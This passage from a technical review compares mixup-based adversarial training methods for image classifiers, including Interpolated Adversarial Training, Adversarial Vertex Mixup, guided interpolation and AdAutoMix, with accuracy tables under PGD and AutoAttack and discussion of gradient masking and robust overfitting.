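Lamb and colleagues compared this with adversarial training that also used half clean and half attacked images, so the two methods differ only in the mixing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

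| Data and network | Clean, no mixing | Clean, mixing | PGD-20, no mixing | PGD-20, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 87.68 | 93.55 | 45.13 | 45.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.88 | 89.88 | 39.00 | 38.38 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 93.86 | 96.53 | 46.53 | 41.60 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.73 | 96.37 | 45.60 | 45.38 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 95.57 per cent accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this by 7.9 points. Adding mixing reduced the drop to 2.0 points, with the same accuracy under PGD-20. The exception was the larger network on SVHN, where mixing lowered accuracy under attack by 4.9 points. Mixing hidden values, as in Manifold Mixup, avoided that loss.

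One proposed explanation is based on memorisation. Researchers froze each network's features and trained a small second network to predict 10,000 random binary labels from them. The second network was right 92 per cent of the time with features from ordinary training and 97 per cent with features from adversarial training, but only 71 per cent when the adversarial training included Manifold Mixup. Adversarial training seems to make a network keep more detail about individual images, and mixing reverses this.

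They also extend the theory of mixup's protected radius. If the model classifies every attacked training image correctly, L_a is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a second perturbation added to the first. The extra radius has the same form as before, R · c_x · E[1 − λ], now measured at the attacked image. With the same illustrative figures for CIFAR-10 (R = 0.02, α = 1), it adds less than 1/255 to the 8/255 the attack already covers. The theorem therefore mainly gives reason to expect that mixing does no harm. In their tests on ResNet-18, mixing raised accuracy slightly at small budgets (from 71.5 to 74.4 per cent at 2/255) and lowered it at large ones (from 25.3 to 21.5 per cent at 10/255).

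The method was published before AutoAttack existed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later ran AutoAttack on their own copies of the model in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*. Their ResNet-18 trained with the method had 90.61 per cent accuracy on clean images, 41.11 per cent under PGD-20 and 36.43 per cent under AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training had 81.72, 51.05 and 47.25 per cent on the same three tests. This comparison is less well matched, because their baseline trained only on attacked images.

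With a larger network, WRN-32-10, the interpolated model still had 50.85 per cent accuracy under PGD-20, but AutoAttack reduced it to 11.51 per cent, while adversarial training kept 50.96 per cent. The 39-point gap between the two attacks means that PGD missed many adversarial examples. The copy may differ from the original, since its clean accuracy of 95.79 per cent is two points higher than Lamb and colleagues reported for a similar network. Even so, their finding of equal robustness with better clean accuracy is based only on PGD.

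The clean half of the loss probably explains most of the gain on clean images. When Bunk and colleagues dropped that half and trained only on mixtures of attacked images, clean accuracy was 82.5 per cent and AutoAttack accuracy was 46.6 per cent, both slightly below the 83.3 and 47.3 per cent of adversarial training without mixing. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) finds that mixing clean images before the attack gives more robustness but lower clean accuracy than mixing attacked images. Bunk and colleagues' PGD and AutoAttack figures show the same trade-off.

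### Attacking through the mixture

When the attack comes first, it ignores the mixture, and when it comes last, it cannot change the two source images separately. Bunk and colleagues put the mixing inside the attack. For each pair, the program:

1. draws λ and starts two perturbations, δ_i and δ_j, at random points in the ε-box
2. forms the mixture λ(x_i + δ_i) + (1 − λ)(x_j + δ_j) and computes its loss against y_m
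3. moves both perturbations one step in the direction that raises this loss and, in the full version, moves λ as well
4. repeats steps 2 and 3, then updates the model on the final mixture

The full version minimises

max_(δ_i, δ_j, λ) KL(y_m ‖ f(λ(x_i + δ_i) + (1 − λ)(x_j + δ_j)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could take for that label. A search over λ therefore cannot raise the loss just by making the label less certain. To keep λ in a fixed range, the program writes it as

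λ = κ + (1 − κ)σ(γ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the attack adjusts γ. With κ = 0.65, the first image always has at least 65 per cent of the weight.

Their ablation, a set of runs that switch parts of the method on and off, used ResNet-18. "Frozen λ" means the attack leaves the randomly drawn mixing ratio unchanged. "Shared δ" means an image gets one perturbation for both mixtures it appears in within a batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The AutoAttack column is for a version with fewer steps, which they ran only on CIFAR-10.

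| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 83.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 56.7 | 25.1 | 24.9 |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| Through the mixture, frozen λ, shared δ | 82.3 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 55.1 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
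| Through the mixture, frozen λ | 80.5 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Through the mixture, shared δ | 81.6 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 28.8 | 28.6 |
| Through the mixture, full method | 79.8 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 29.2 | 29.1 |

The full method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.6 per cent under the complete AutoAttack, almost the same as under the reduced version. In most cases the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples after the other three attacks had run, which is good evidence against severe gradient masking.

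The gain still depends heavily on the attack. Compared with adversarial training alone, the full method gains 4.2 points under PGD-100 but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it loses 3.5 points on clean images. When the attack changes from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, accuracy falls by 2.5 points for the attack-only model, 4.8 for the mix-then-attack model and 5.3 for the full method, so PGD seems to be a weaker test for models trained on mixed labels. The CIFAR-100 gain of 4.2 points under PGD-100 may shrink in the same way, but Bunk and colleagues report no AutoAttack figures for that data set.

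They also tested a larger network, WRN-34, on CIFAR-10 with the standard AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 86.20 | 56.54 | 51.99 |
| Through the mixture, λ optimised | 85.11 | 58.31 | 52.64 |
| The same, with labels from geometry | 85.04 | 58.34 | 52.69 |

The gain under AutoAttack is 0.65 points here, less than half the gain on the smaller network. Recomputing the label from the positions of the perturbed points added only 0.05 points.

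### Does the attack search a larger region?

Bunk and colleagues explain their results geometrically. They argue that two movable endpoints let the attack reach a larger volume than an attack on the finished mixture, and so find worse points. For a fixed λ, this is not true. The perturbed mixture is

λ(x_i + δ_i) + (1 − λ)(x_j + δ_j) = x_m + [λδ_i + (1 − λ)δ_j]

Each entry of the term in square brackets is a weighted average of two numbers between −ε and ε, so it also lies in that range. The attack therefore stays within the ε-box around x_m, and it can reach every point of the box because setting δ_i = δ_j = δ gives x_m + δ. The two attacks search the same region, so with the same label they have the same maximum.

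They also take nearly the same steps. The gradient with respect to δ_i is λ times the gradient at the mixture, and the gradient with respect to δ_j is 1 − λ times it. PGD uses only the signs, which are equal, so both perturbations move the same way by the same amount, and so does the mixture. Two small differences remain:

- **The starting point.** An average of two random perturbations tends to lie closer to the centre of the box than a single one. At λ = 0.5 its typical size is about 71 per cent as large.
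- **The edges.** PGD stops each perturbation separately at the edge of its own box. If λ = 0.5 and one pixel has δ_i = 8/255 and δ_j = 0, the mixture is off by 4/255. A further step of 4/255 moves only δ_j, so the mixture reaches 6/255 and not 8/255.

On ResNet-18, the attack took five steps of 4/255, which is enough to cross the 16/255-wide box. If the gradient's signs stay the same throughout, both attacks end in the same corner wherever they start.

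In the ablation, the method with frozen λ and separate perturbations should behave almost like mixing first and attacking second. Under PGD-100 it does, scoring 52.2 per cent against 51.9, but it is 1.1 points better under AutoAttack and 2.0 points better on clean images. The search region is no larger and the labels follow the same rule in both versions, so the difference must come from the starting point, the path of the attack, the distribution of mixing ratios or chance. The full method redraws any λ below 0.65, and if the frozen version did so too, it trained on mixtures closer to real images. The table gives no spread over repeated runs to show how much chance matters, but in Rice and colleagues' experiment with mixup, robust error varied by about 1.3 points over the last five epochs, or passes through the training data.

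Optimising λ enlarges the region, because the mixture can then move along the line between the two images. On CIFAR-10, optimising λ raised accuracy by 1.8 points under PGD-100 but only 0.5 under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered PGD-100 accuracy by 0.1. The full method beats mixing first by 1.6 points under AutoAttack, so the larger region can explain at most about a third of that gap.

The runs with a shared perturbation fit this account. In those runs, a single perturbation is applied to two mixtures at once and may suit neither, so the attack is weaker. Separate perturbations raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points with λ frozen and 0.4 with λ optimised. But an attack on the finished mixture already has a separate perturbation for each mixture, so using separate ones corrects a weakness of the shared version and gives no advantage over the older baseline.

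### Mixing an image with a point beyond its adversarial example

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, do not use a second image at all. Their explanation for poor robustness on new images is that adversarial training relies too heavily on the features that happen to withstand attack in the training set. They use softer labels to counter this. For each image x, the program:

1. runs PGD to find a perturbation δ
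2. extends it to a "vertex", x_v = x + γδ, with γ = 2 on CIFAR-10
3. draws λ evenly between 0 and 1 and forms λx + (1 − λ)x_v
4. updates the model on this point with a label that grows softer towards the vertex

With their settings for CIFAR-10, the label at the vertex gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1. If u stands for this uniform label, the loss is

ℓ(f(λx + (1 − λ)x_v), λy + (1 − λ)u)

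At λ = 0.5, the input is the ordinary adversarial example x + δ, and the label assigns probability 0.55 to the correct class and 0.05 to each other class. When λ is below 0.5, the input lies outside the perturbation budget.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10. CW-20 is PGD with the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The label smoothing row shows adversarial training without mixing, where the correct class always has a label of 0.8.

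| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.88 | 62.68 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| With label smoothing | 87.28 | 66.09 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.24 | 78.25 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

The method improves on adversarial training by 11.9 points under PGD-20 but 6.3 under CW-20. Label smoothing alone accounts for 4.5 of the 11.9 points and 3.3 of the 6.3, so about half of the gain under CW-20 does not depend on mixing. On CIFAR-100, the method raised clean accuracy from 61.29 to 74.81 per cent and PGD-20 accuracy from 25.17 to 38.49 per cent.

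Lee and colleagues noticed the weaker result under CW-20 and warned that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training. They tried to fix this by combining the method with Feature Scatter, a defence that generates the perturbations for a batch jointly to make them more varied. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 82.31 per cent under PGD-20 and 69.50 per cent under CW with 100 steps. On CIFAR-100, it classified 78.92 per cent of images correctly after an FGSM attack and 78.62 per cent without one. They attribute this to the method's interpolation and the larger γ they used there. But if an attack leaves a model slightly more accurate, the gradient it follows points the wrong way. More direct evidence against Feature Scatter appears below.

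### Mixing the images that the attack defeats

Chen and colleagues choose which images to mix. They call a training image "attackable" if PGD can make the current model misclassify it, and they observe that such images grow scarce as adversarial training proceeds. Their guided interpolation framework makes more of them:

1. During each epoch, the program records the original images on which the attack succeeded.
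2. In the next epoch, it pairs these images at random and mixes them with λ fixed at 0.5.
3. It fills half of each batch with original images and half with mixtures, and runs PGD on all of them.
4. It updates the model on the mean loss over the batch.

The loss on the mixtures is the same as for mixing first and attacking second, but the pairs are chosen more narrowly. About 90 per cent of these mixtures were attackable, meaning that after PGD the model's answer matched neither source image. The share was much lower with random pairs.

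They fix λ because they think adversarial training needs a model whose output stays constant around each image and changes sharply between classes. With a random λ, the model instead learns the straight-line transition that plain mixup is designed to produce. In their tests, λ = 0.5 gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 than a λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with and without guided interpolation. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near a class boundary, and FastAT uses a single-step attack. The first three columns of figures show results for the best checkpoint.

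| Network and method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 81.72 | 51.05 | 47.25 | 43.28 |
| The same, guided | 81.59 | 53.57 | 47.91 | 45.59 |
| WRN-32-10, adversarial training | 86.73 | 53.66 | 50.96 | 45.82 |
| The same, guided | 86.49 | 55.92 | 51.92 | 46.70 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92 | 55.33 | 52.54 | 50.09 |
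| The same, guided | 83.64 | 57.45 | 53.37 | 53.08 |
| WRN-32-10, GAIRAT | 86.31 | 56.69 | 42.26 | 41.14 |
| The same, guided | 84.59 | 64.97 | 44.84 | 43.24 |
| WRN-32-10, FastAT | 88.38 | 46.14 | 43.70 | 0.03 |
| The same, guided | 88.83 | 48.42 | 41.91 | 0.00 |

In the first three pairs, accuracy rises by 2.1 to 2.5 points under PGD-20 and by 0.7 to 1.0 points under AutoAttack, with little loss on clean images. With FastAT, guidance raises accuracy under PGD-20 but lowers it under AutoAttack.

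The gain of 8.28 points for GAIRAT under PGD-20 is the largest in the table and the least reliable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports gradient masking in GAIRAT. The model's gradients are almost zero for some vulnerable images, so PGD barely changes them, and the model does much worse under three of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Guidance still adds 2.6 points under AutoAttack, but the result is well below that of plain adversarial training on the same network.

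Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that the same change in training can raise accuracy under one attack and lower it under another. When they trained the guided ResNet-18 on CW examples instead of PGD examples, accuracy rose from 53.57 to 59.65 per cent under PGD-20 but fell from 50.07 to 47.79 per cent under CW.

### Gradient masking in Adversarial Interpolation training

The clearest case of masking in this family is Adversarial Interpolation training, a related defence that perturbs each training image towards another one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested it and ten other published defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row, for comparison, shows adversarial training with extra unlabelled images.

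| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 88.0 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 |

Adversarial Interpolation appears 14.5 points more robust than the comparison model under PGD but is 18 points less robust under AutoAttack. Two other results also suggest that PGD overstates its robustness. Doubling the perturbation budget should make an attack far more successful, as it does for the comparison model, but it lowers Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy by only 3.5 points. Adversarial Interpolation still classifies 4 per cent of images correctly under an attack with an unlimited budget, which should always succeed.

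Gomes also plotted the loss along the direction of the gradient. In models that mask their gradients, the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then drops quickly. A gradient attack follows the early rise and ends up where the loss is low again.

Feature Scatter passes the test with no limit, yet its accuracy is 28.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) similarly argues that other leading defences generally pass the standard checks but may still mask their gradients. This affects how much weight to give Lamb and colleagues' own checks on Interpolated Adversarial Training. They showed that attacks built on a different model were weaker, that attacks with very large budgets succeeded on every image, and that 1,000 PGD steps were little more effective than 100. All of these checks used ResNet-18, on which Chen and colleagues later found a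 gap of less than five points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack; the 39-point gap appeared on a larger network.

### Robust overfitting and simpler remedies

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can fall as training continues, whereas in ordinary training accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice and colleagues found that a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached 56.8 per cent accuracy under PGD shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. That accuracy fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting. It also occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on ImageNet robust accuracy fell from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent at a budget of 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it.

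Mixing is an obvious remedy to try because it supplies new training points. The simplest alternative is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy during training on images held out from the training set (1,000 here) and keeping the model that scores best. Rice and colleagues compared several remedies using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD in per cent.

| Remedy | End of training | Best moment |
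|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Penalty on large weights | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| 500,000 extra images with automatic labels | 52.9 | 59.8 |

Mixup does not stop the decline in robust accuracy, and it improves the best checkpoint of adversarial training by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.5 points from extra images. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published advantage came largely from using an early checkpoint.

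Guided interpolation has the same limitation. It reduces the late decline in ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.0 to 2.3 points, but the guided model is less accurate at its last epoch (45.59 per cent) than the model from unguided adversarial training is at its best (47.25 per cent). The same holds for adversarial training of WRN-32-10. With TRADES and GAIRAT, however, the guided model finishes above the unguided model's best checkpoint, by 0.5 and 1.0 points respectively.

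Weight averaging, which uses a running mean of the model's parameters as the final model, is another remedy that takes little compute. Chen and colleagues included a method that combines it with distillation, in which the model also learns from the outputs of other trained models. At the last epoch, the combined method scored 1.9 points below guided interpolation under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 1.4 points above it on WRN-32-10.

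Mixup and checkpoint averaging work better together than either does alone. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Rebuffi and colleagues, starts from the finding that mixup slows robust overfitting without improving the best checkpoint. Averaging needs a long stretch of good checkpoints, because it gains little when the models are getting worse. Mixup provides that stretch by slowing the decline, and combining the two improved robust accuracy.

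CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, did better still. Its averaged model's robust accuracy rose throughout training and ended well above the best result from any other augmentation tested. In a follow-up, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), augmentation with averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.20 to 60.07 per cent without outside data. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to an ensemble effect, in which averaging combines checkpoints that have the same overall accuracy but make different individual mistakes.

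Among the adversarial mixing methods above, only guided TRADES gains more than these 2.87 points under AutoAttack, and only at the last epoch, when the unguided model has already declined. Augmentation with weight averaging needs only the usual attack, with no extra search for hard mixtures. Bunk et al. and Chen et al. compared their methods with adversarial training without weight averaging, so part of their gains might disappear against a fairer baseline that includes it.

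### Mixing in the strongest current recipes

The leading recipes now rely on a different source of new training points. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a standard approach that trains on images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures. For CIFAR-10 the recipe combines:

- up to 50 million generated images
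- PGD with 10 steps and the TRADES loss
- weight averaging

Huang and colleagues add a term that moves the classifier's internal features closer to those of the diffusion model. With this term, a vision transformer correctly classified 95.13 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 72.03 per cent under AutoAttack. A separate group's 2025 recipe, identical except that it lacks this term, gave 94.35 and 71.31 per cent.

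The training set-up that Huang and colleagues describe still uses weight averaging, which made mixing useful in 2021, but it includes neither mixup nor CutMix. Generated images have probably replaced mixing, because they also keep the model from running out of examples it has not yet fitted, and each shows a single object with an unambiguous label. Huang and colleagues consider generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

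The effect is also much larger. In their tables, adversarial training of WRN-34-10 without generated images scores 55.27 per cent under AutoAttack. The somewhat smaller WRN-28-10 scores 63.35 per cent with one million generated images and 67.31 per cent with 20 million images and longer training.

The diffusion model needs no real images beyond the original training set, but generating and training on millions of pictures takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues estimate that their experiments took 6,000 GPU hours in total. Mixing adds almost no computation to adversarial training, so it could still suit small projects or data that is hard to generate. Huang and colleagues did not test mixing on top of the generated images, so it may still help at that scale.

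## Does searching for the hardest mixture improve accuracy and reliability?

Some adversarial mixup methods search over the mixing ratio or the mask instead of perturbing pixels. They usually aim to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, not resistance to an attacker. They often beat plain mixup by several points, but most of that gain comes from learning where to mix. The adversarial part adds much less, and on some networks it lowers accuracy.

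### Searching over the ratio

Directional adversarial training, the scheme that Archambault and colleagues used to analyse mixup, moves an image a random fraction of the way towards another image and keeps its label. Plain mixup is equivalent to some of these schemes. The others correspond to a wider family, "untied" mixup, in which an image's weight in the label can differ from its weight in the mixture. If the directional scheme draws its ratio from a Beta(a, b) distribution, their formula for the first image's weight in the label reduces to

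γ(λ) = λ^(a−b) / (λ^(a−b) + (1 − λ)^(a−b))

When a − b = 1, this equals λ, as in plain mixup. Their best setting for CIFAR-100 was Beta(1.4, 0.7), which labels a mixture that is 70 per cent cat as only 64 per cent cat. For CIFAR-10 it was Beta(2.2, 0.9), which labels the same mixture as 75 per cent cat.

Untying the label made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, the average error over 100 runs was 21.86 per cent with the label untied, 21.94 with plain mixup and 24.93 without mixing. On CIFAR-10, untied and plain mixup both had an error of about 4.17 per cent. Archambault and colleagues searched only a few settings by hand, and suggested that a better design would choose the ratio separately for each pair.

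The Adversarial Mixing Policy of Liu and colleagues does this with a gradient. They argue that mixup's straight-line rule is too strict, especially when data are scarce, and that a model trained under it can underfit. Their method loosens the rule slightly. For each pair of sentences, the program:

1. draws λ at random, mixes the pair and computes the loss
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to λ and limits its size to 1
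3. shifts the ratio to λ′ = λ + 0.002 × gradient
4. mixes the inputs again with λ′ but leaves the label at λ
5. trains on whichever of the two mixtures has the higher loss

Words cannot be averaged directly, so the program blends either the lists of numbers that represent them or the values in the network's last hidden layer. The table shows results for blending in the last hidden layer, given as percentage error rates on TREC, a set of questions to sort into six types. The CNN is a small network that starts from ready-made word representations, and BERT is a larger language model already trained on a lot of text.

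| Training method | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Random ratio | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Shifted ratio | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Shifted ratio, keeping the higher loss | 4.6 | 2.1 |

On the CNN, the search lowers the error by 2.1 points, more than mixing does. On BERT, mixing accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.5-point reduction. Liu and colleagues tuned their method on this CNN and acknowledge that this may explain the CNN's larger gains. The TREC test set has only 500 questions, so 2.1 points is about ten questions. The search shifts the mixing ratio by at most 0.002, and it is unclear why such a small shift would matter so much.

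Adversarial mixup lowered BERT's error by 0.1 to 0.4 points on all five data sets, compared with choosing mixing ratios at random. It helped more with very little data. With 160 training questions, the error fell from 51.0 to 42.1 per cent, although the standard deviation between runs was 7.3 points. The search did not help where mixing did harm. On one set of film reviews, plain mixup raised the error of a CNN without pretrained word embeddings from 17.6 to 19.9 per cent, and adversarial mixup also gave 19.9 per cent.

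### A generator that produces hard masks

A mask can set the mixture separately at every point of an image, whereas a single ratio applies to the whole image. In *AutoMix*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) train a small network, the generator, to produce masks while the classifier trains. Both networks are trained to lower the classification loss on the mixtures. Qin, Jin and colleagues argue in *Adversarial AutoMixup* that this leads to easy mixtures that look much alike, so the classifier can still overfit over a long training run. Their method, AdAutoMix, instead trains the generator to raise the classifier's loss.

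The generator can combine more than two images, and by default it combines three. It builds a mixture as follows:

1. An encoder turns each image x_n into a grid of features. The encoder is a slowly changing copy of the classifier's first three layers.
2. The program adds an extra layer to each grid, filled with that image's ratio λ_n. The ratios add up to 1.
3. An attention step compares the features of each image with those of the others and gives every location a score for each image.
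4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 across the images at each location.
5. The program enlarges these weights to the size of the images, which gives one mask M_n per image.

The mixture and its label are

x_mix = Σ M_n ⊙ x_n

y_mix = Σ λ_n y_n

The generator controls the masks but not the ratios, so it cannot raise the loss just by choosing a less certain label. It can raise the loss by hiding the objects named in the label, however, and such a mixture would teach the classifier little. AdAutoMix uses two terms to discourage this. With f for the classifier, f̂ for an averaged copy of it called the teacher, and the default weights, the generator maximises

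ℓ(f(x_mix), y_mix) − 0.3 ℓ(f̂(x_mix), y_mix) + 0.7 Σ λ_n cos(f̂(x_mix), f̂(x_n))

The first term rewards mixtures that the classifier gets wrong. The teacher's loss penalises the generator, so the best mixtures are hard for the current classifier but still recognisable to the teacher. The cosine term rewards mixtures that the teacher represents much as it represents the original images.

Suppose one mask gives a classifier loss of 2.0, a teacher loss of 1.0 and an average cosine of 0.8. Its score is 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.56 = 2.26. Another mask hides most of both objects and gives a classifier loss of 2.5, a teacher loss of 3.0 and an average cosine of 0.3. Its score is 2.5 − 0.9 + 0.21 = 1.81. Training therefore pushes the generator toward the first mask, even though the second is harder for the classifier.

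The classifier minimises

ℓ(f(x_mix), y_mix) + 0.5 ℓ(f(Σ λ_n x_n), y_mix) + 0.5 Σ λ_n ℓ(f(x_n), y_n)

so it trains on the generator's mixtures, on plain blends of the same images and on the unmixed images. For each batch, the program takes one or more steps that lower the classifier's loss, then one or more that raise the generator's score. It then moves the teacher slightly towards the current classifier:

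teacher weights ← ξ × teacher weights + (1 − ξ) × classifier weights

The constant ξ starts at 0.999 and rises to 1 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. Peng and colleagues later adapted this kind of generator for machine unlearning.

### How much does the adversarial part add?

Qin and colleagues compared AdAutoMix with plain mixup, AutoMix and several other methods. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

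| Training method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 78.04 | 61.68 | 70.04 | 76.83 |
| Plain mixup | 79.12 | 63.86 | 69.98 | 77.12 |
| AutoMix | 82.04 | 67.33 | 70.50 | 77.91 |
| AdAutoMix | 82.32 | 69.19 | 70.86 | 78.04 |

AdAutoMix has the best score in every column. On CIFAR-100 it beats plain mixup by 3.20 points, but AutoMix, whose generator makes the mixtures easier, already gains 2.92 of those points. AdAutoMix's lead over AutoMix is largest on Tiny-ImageNet, at 1.86 points, and is only 0.13 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

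Even these leads do not measure the effect of the adversarial part alone, because AdAutoMix also uses a different generator and mixes three images where AutoMix mixes two. With two images, AdAutoMix scored 82.16 per cent on CIFAR-100, 0.12 points above AutoMix. Adding a third image raised accuracy by another 0.16 points, while a fourth and fifth lowered it.

AdAutoMix's lead over AutoMix also depends on the length of training. On CIFAR-100, AdAutoMix scored 81.55 per cent after 200 epochs and AutoMix scored 80.02, a lead of 1.53 points. After 800 epochs, the length used for the table, the lead was 0.28 points. If harder mixtures helped mainly by preventing overfitting in long runs, the lead should have grown.

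In an ablation on CIFAR-100, Qin and colleagues add the parts of the method one at a time. The runs used three images, and the ResNet-18 figures are for 200 epochs. ResNeXt-50 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| Version | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generator only | 79.38 | 82.84 |
| With losses on plain blends and unmixed images | 80.04 | 84.12 |
| With the teacher and cosine terms as well | 81.55 | 84.40 |

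On ResNet-18, the unrestrained generator does worse than AutoMix's 80.02 per cent. With the ordinary training losses added, it matches AutoMix, and it beats AutoMix only when the terms that restrain the generator are added too. Of the gain from those terms, the teacher accounts for 1.28 points and the cosine term for 0.23. The hardest mixtures the generator can find are therefore not the most useful ones. On ResNeXt-50, the ordinary losses matter more, adding 1.28 points, and the restraining terms add only 0.28.

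A plot in the same paper shows better results with the adversarial objective than without it. The ablation table doesn't include this comparison, though, so it lacks the most direct measure of the objective's contribution.

Other adversarial methods did worse in a comparison on ResNet-18. Accuracy was 76.42 per cent without mixing and 78.52 per cent with plain mixup. Two adversarial augmentation methods reached 77.45 and 78.86 per cent. A third, designed to adapt a model to a new kind of image, reached 54.01 per cent.

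### Vision transformers

ResNets process images with small sliding filters, while vision transformers cut an image into patches and use attention to relate the patches. On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, AdAutoMix beat AutoMix by 1.66 points on CIFAR-100, but AutoMix mostly did better in a later comparison on other transformers.

That comparison comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*. It is not fully independent, because Xin Jin, the first author, also helped to develop AdAutoMix. MergeMix merges similar patches to save computation, then builds the mask from those that receive the most attention, without an adversarial search. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five vision transformers on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs.

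| Training method | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 64.70 | 65.81 | 62.64 | 63.33 | 61.83 |
| Plain mixup | 69.47 | 69.98 | 68.67 | 69.66 | 67.90 |
| CutMix | 75.98 | 74.21 | 69.67 | 72.18 | 68.97 |
| AutoMix | 72.91 | 76.24 | 68.44 | 73.40 | 72.10 |
| AdAutoMix | 72.83 | 72.63 | 69.66 | 71.43 | 69.69 |
| MergeMix | 77.46 | 78.68 | 77.02 | 75.75 | 76.19 |

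AdAutoMix trails AutoMix on four of the five networks, by up to 3.61 points. CutMix, which uses random masks, also matches or beats AdAutoMix on four. With training extended to 600 epochs, AutoMix still leads AdAutoMix by 3.19 points on DeiT-Tiny and 1.97 on DeiT-Small.

AdAutoMix's settings may suit ResNets better than these transformers. Jin and colleagues also had an interest in showing that MergeMix beats both older methods, but they had no reason to favor one of those methods over the other. The result makes it unlikely that hard masks are better than easy ones in general.

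### Corrupted and partly hidden images

Images given to a deployed model may contain blur, fog or partly hidden objects. Unlike adversarial attacks, these problems are not designed to fool the model. Researchers often test for them with CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity.

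On the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, Qin and colleagues report 51.44 per cent accuracy for AdAutoMix, 50.75 for AutoMix, and 51.04 for PuzzleMix, which builds its masks from the most informative regions. AdAutoMix leads AutoMix by 0.69 points on these images, compared with 1.53 points for the same networks on clean images. AdAutoMix therefore loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AutoMix does, and it scores higher on corrupted images because its clean accuracy is higher.

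The experiments also included an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, under which the error was 75.66 per cent for AdAutoMix and 82.67 per cent for AutoMix. This seven-point lead is weak evidence of robustness because FGSM was the only adversarial attack tested.

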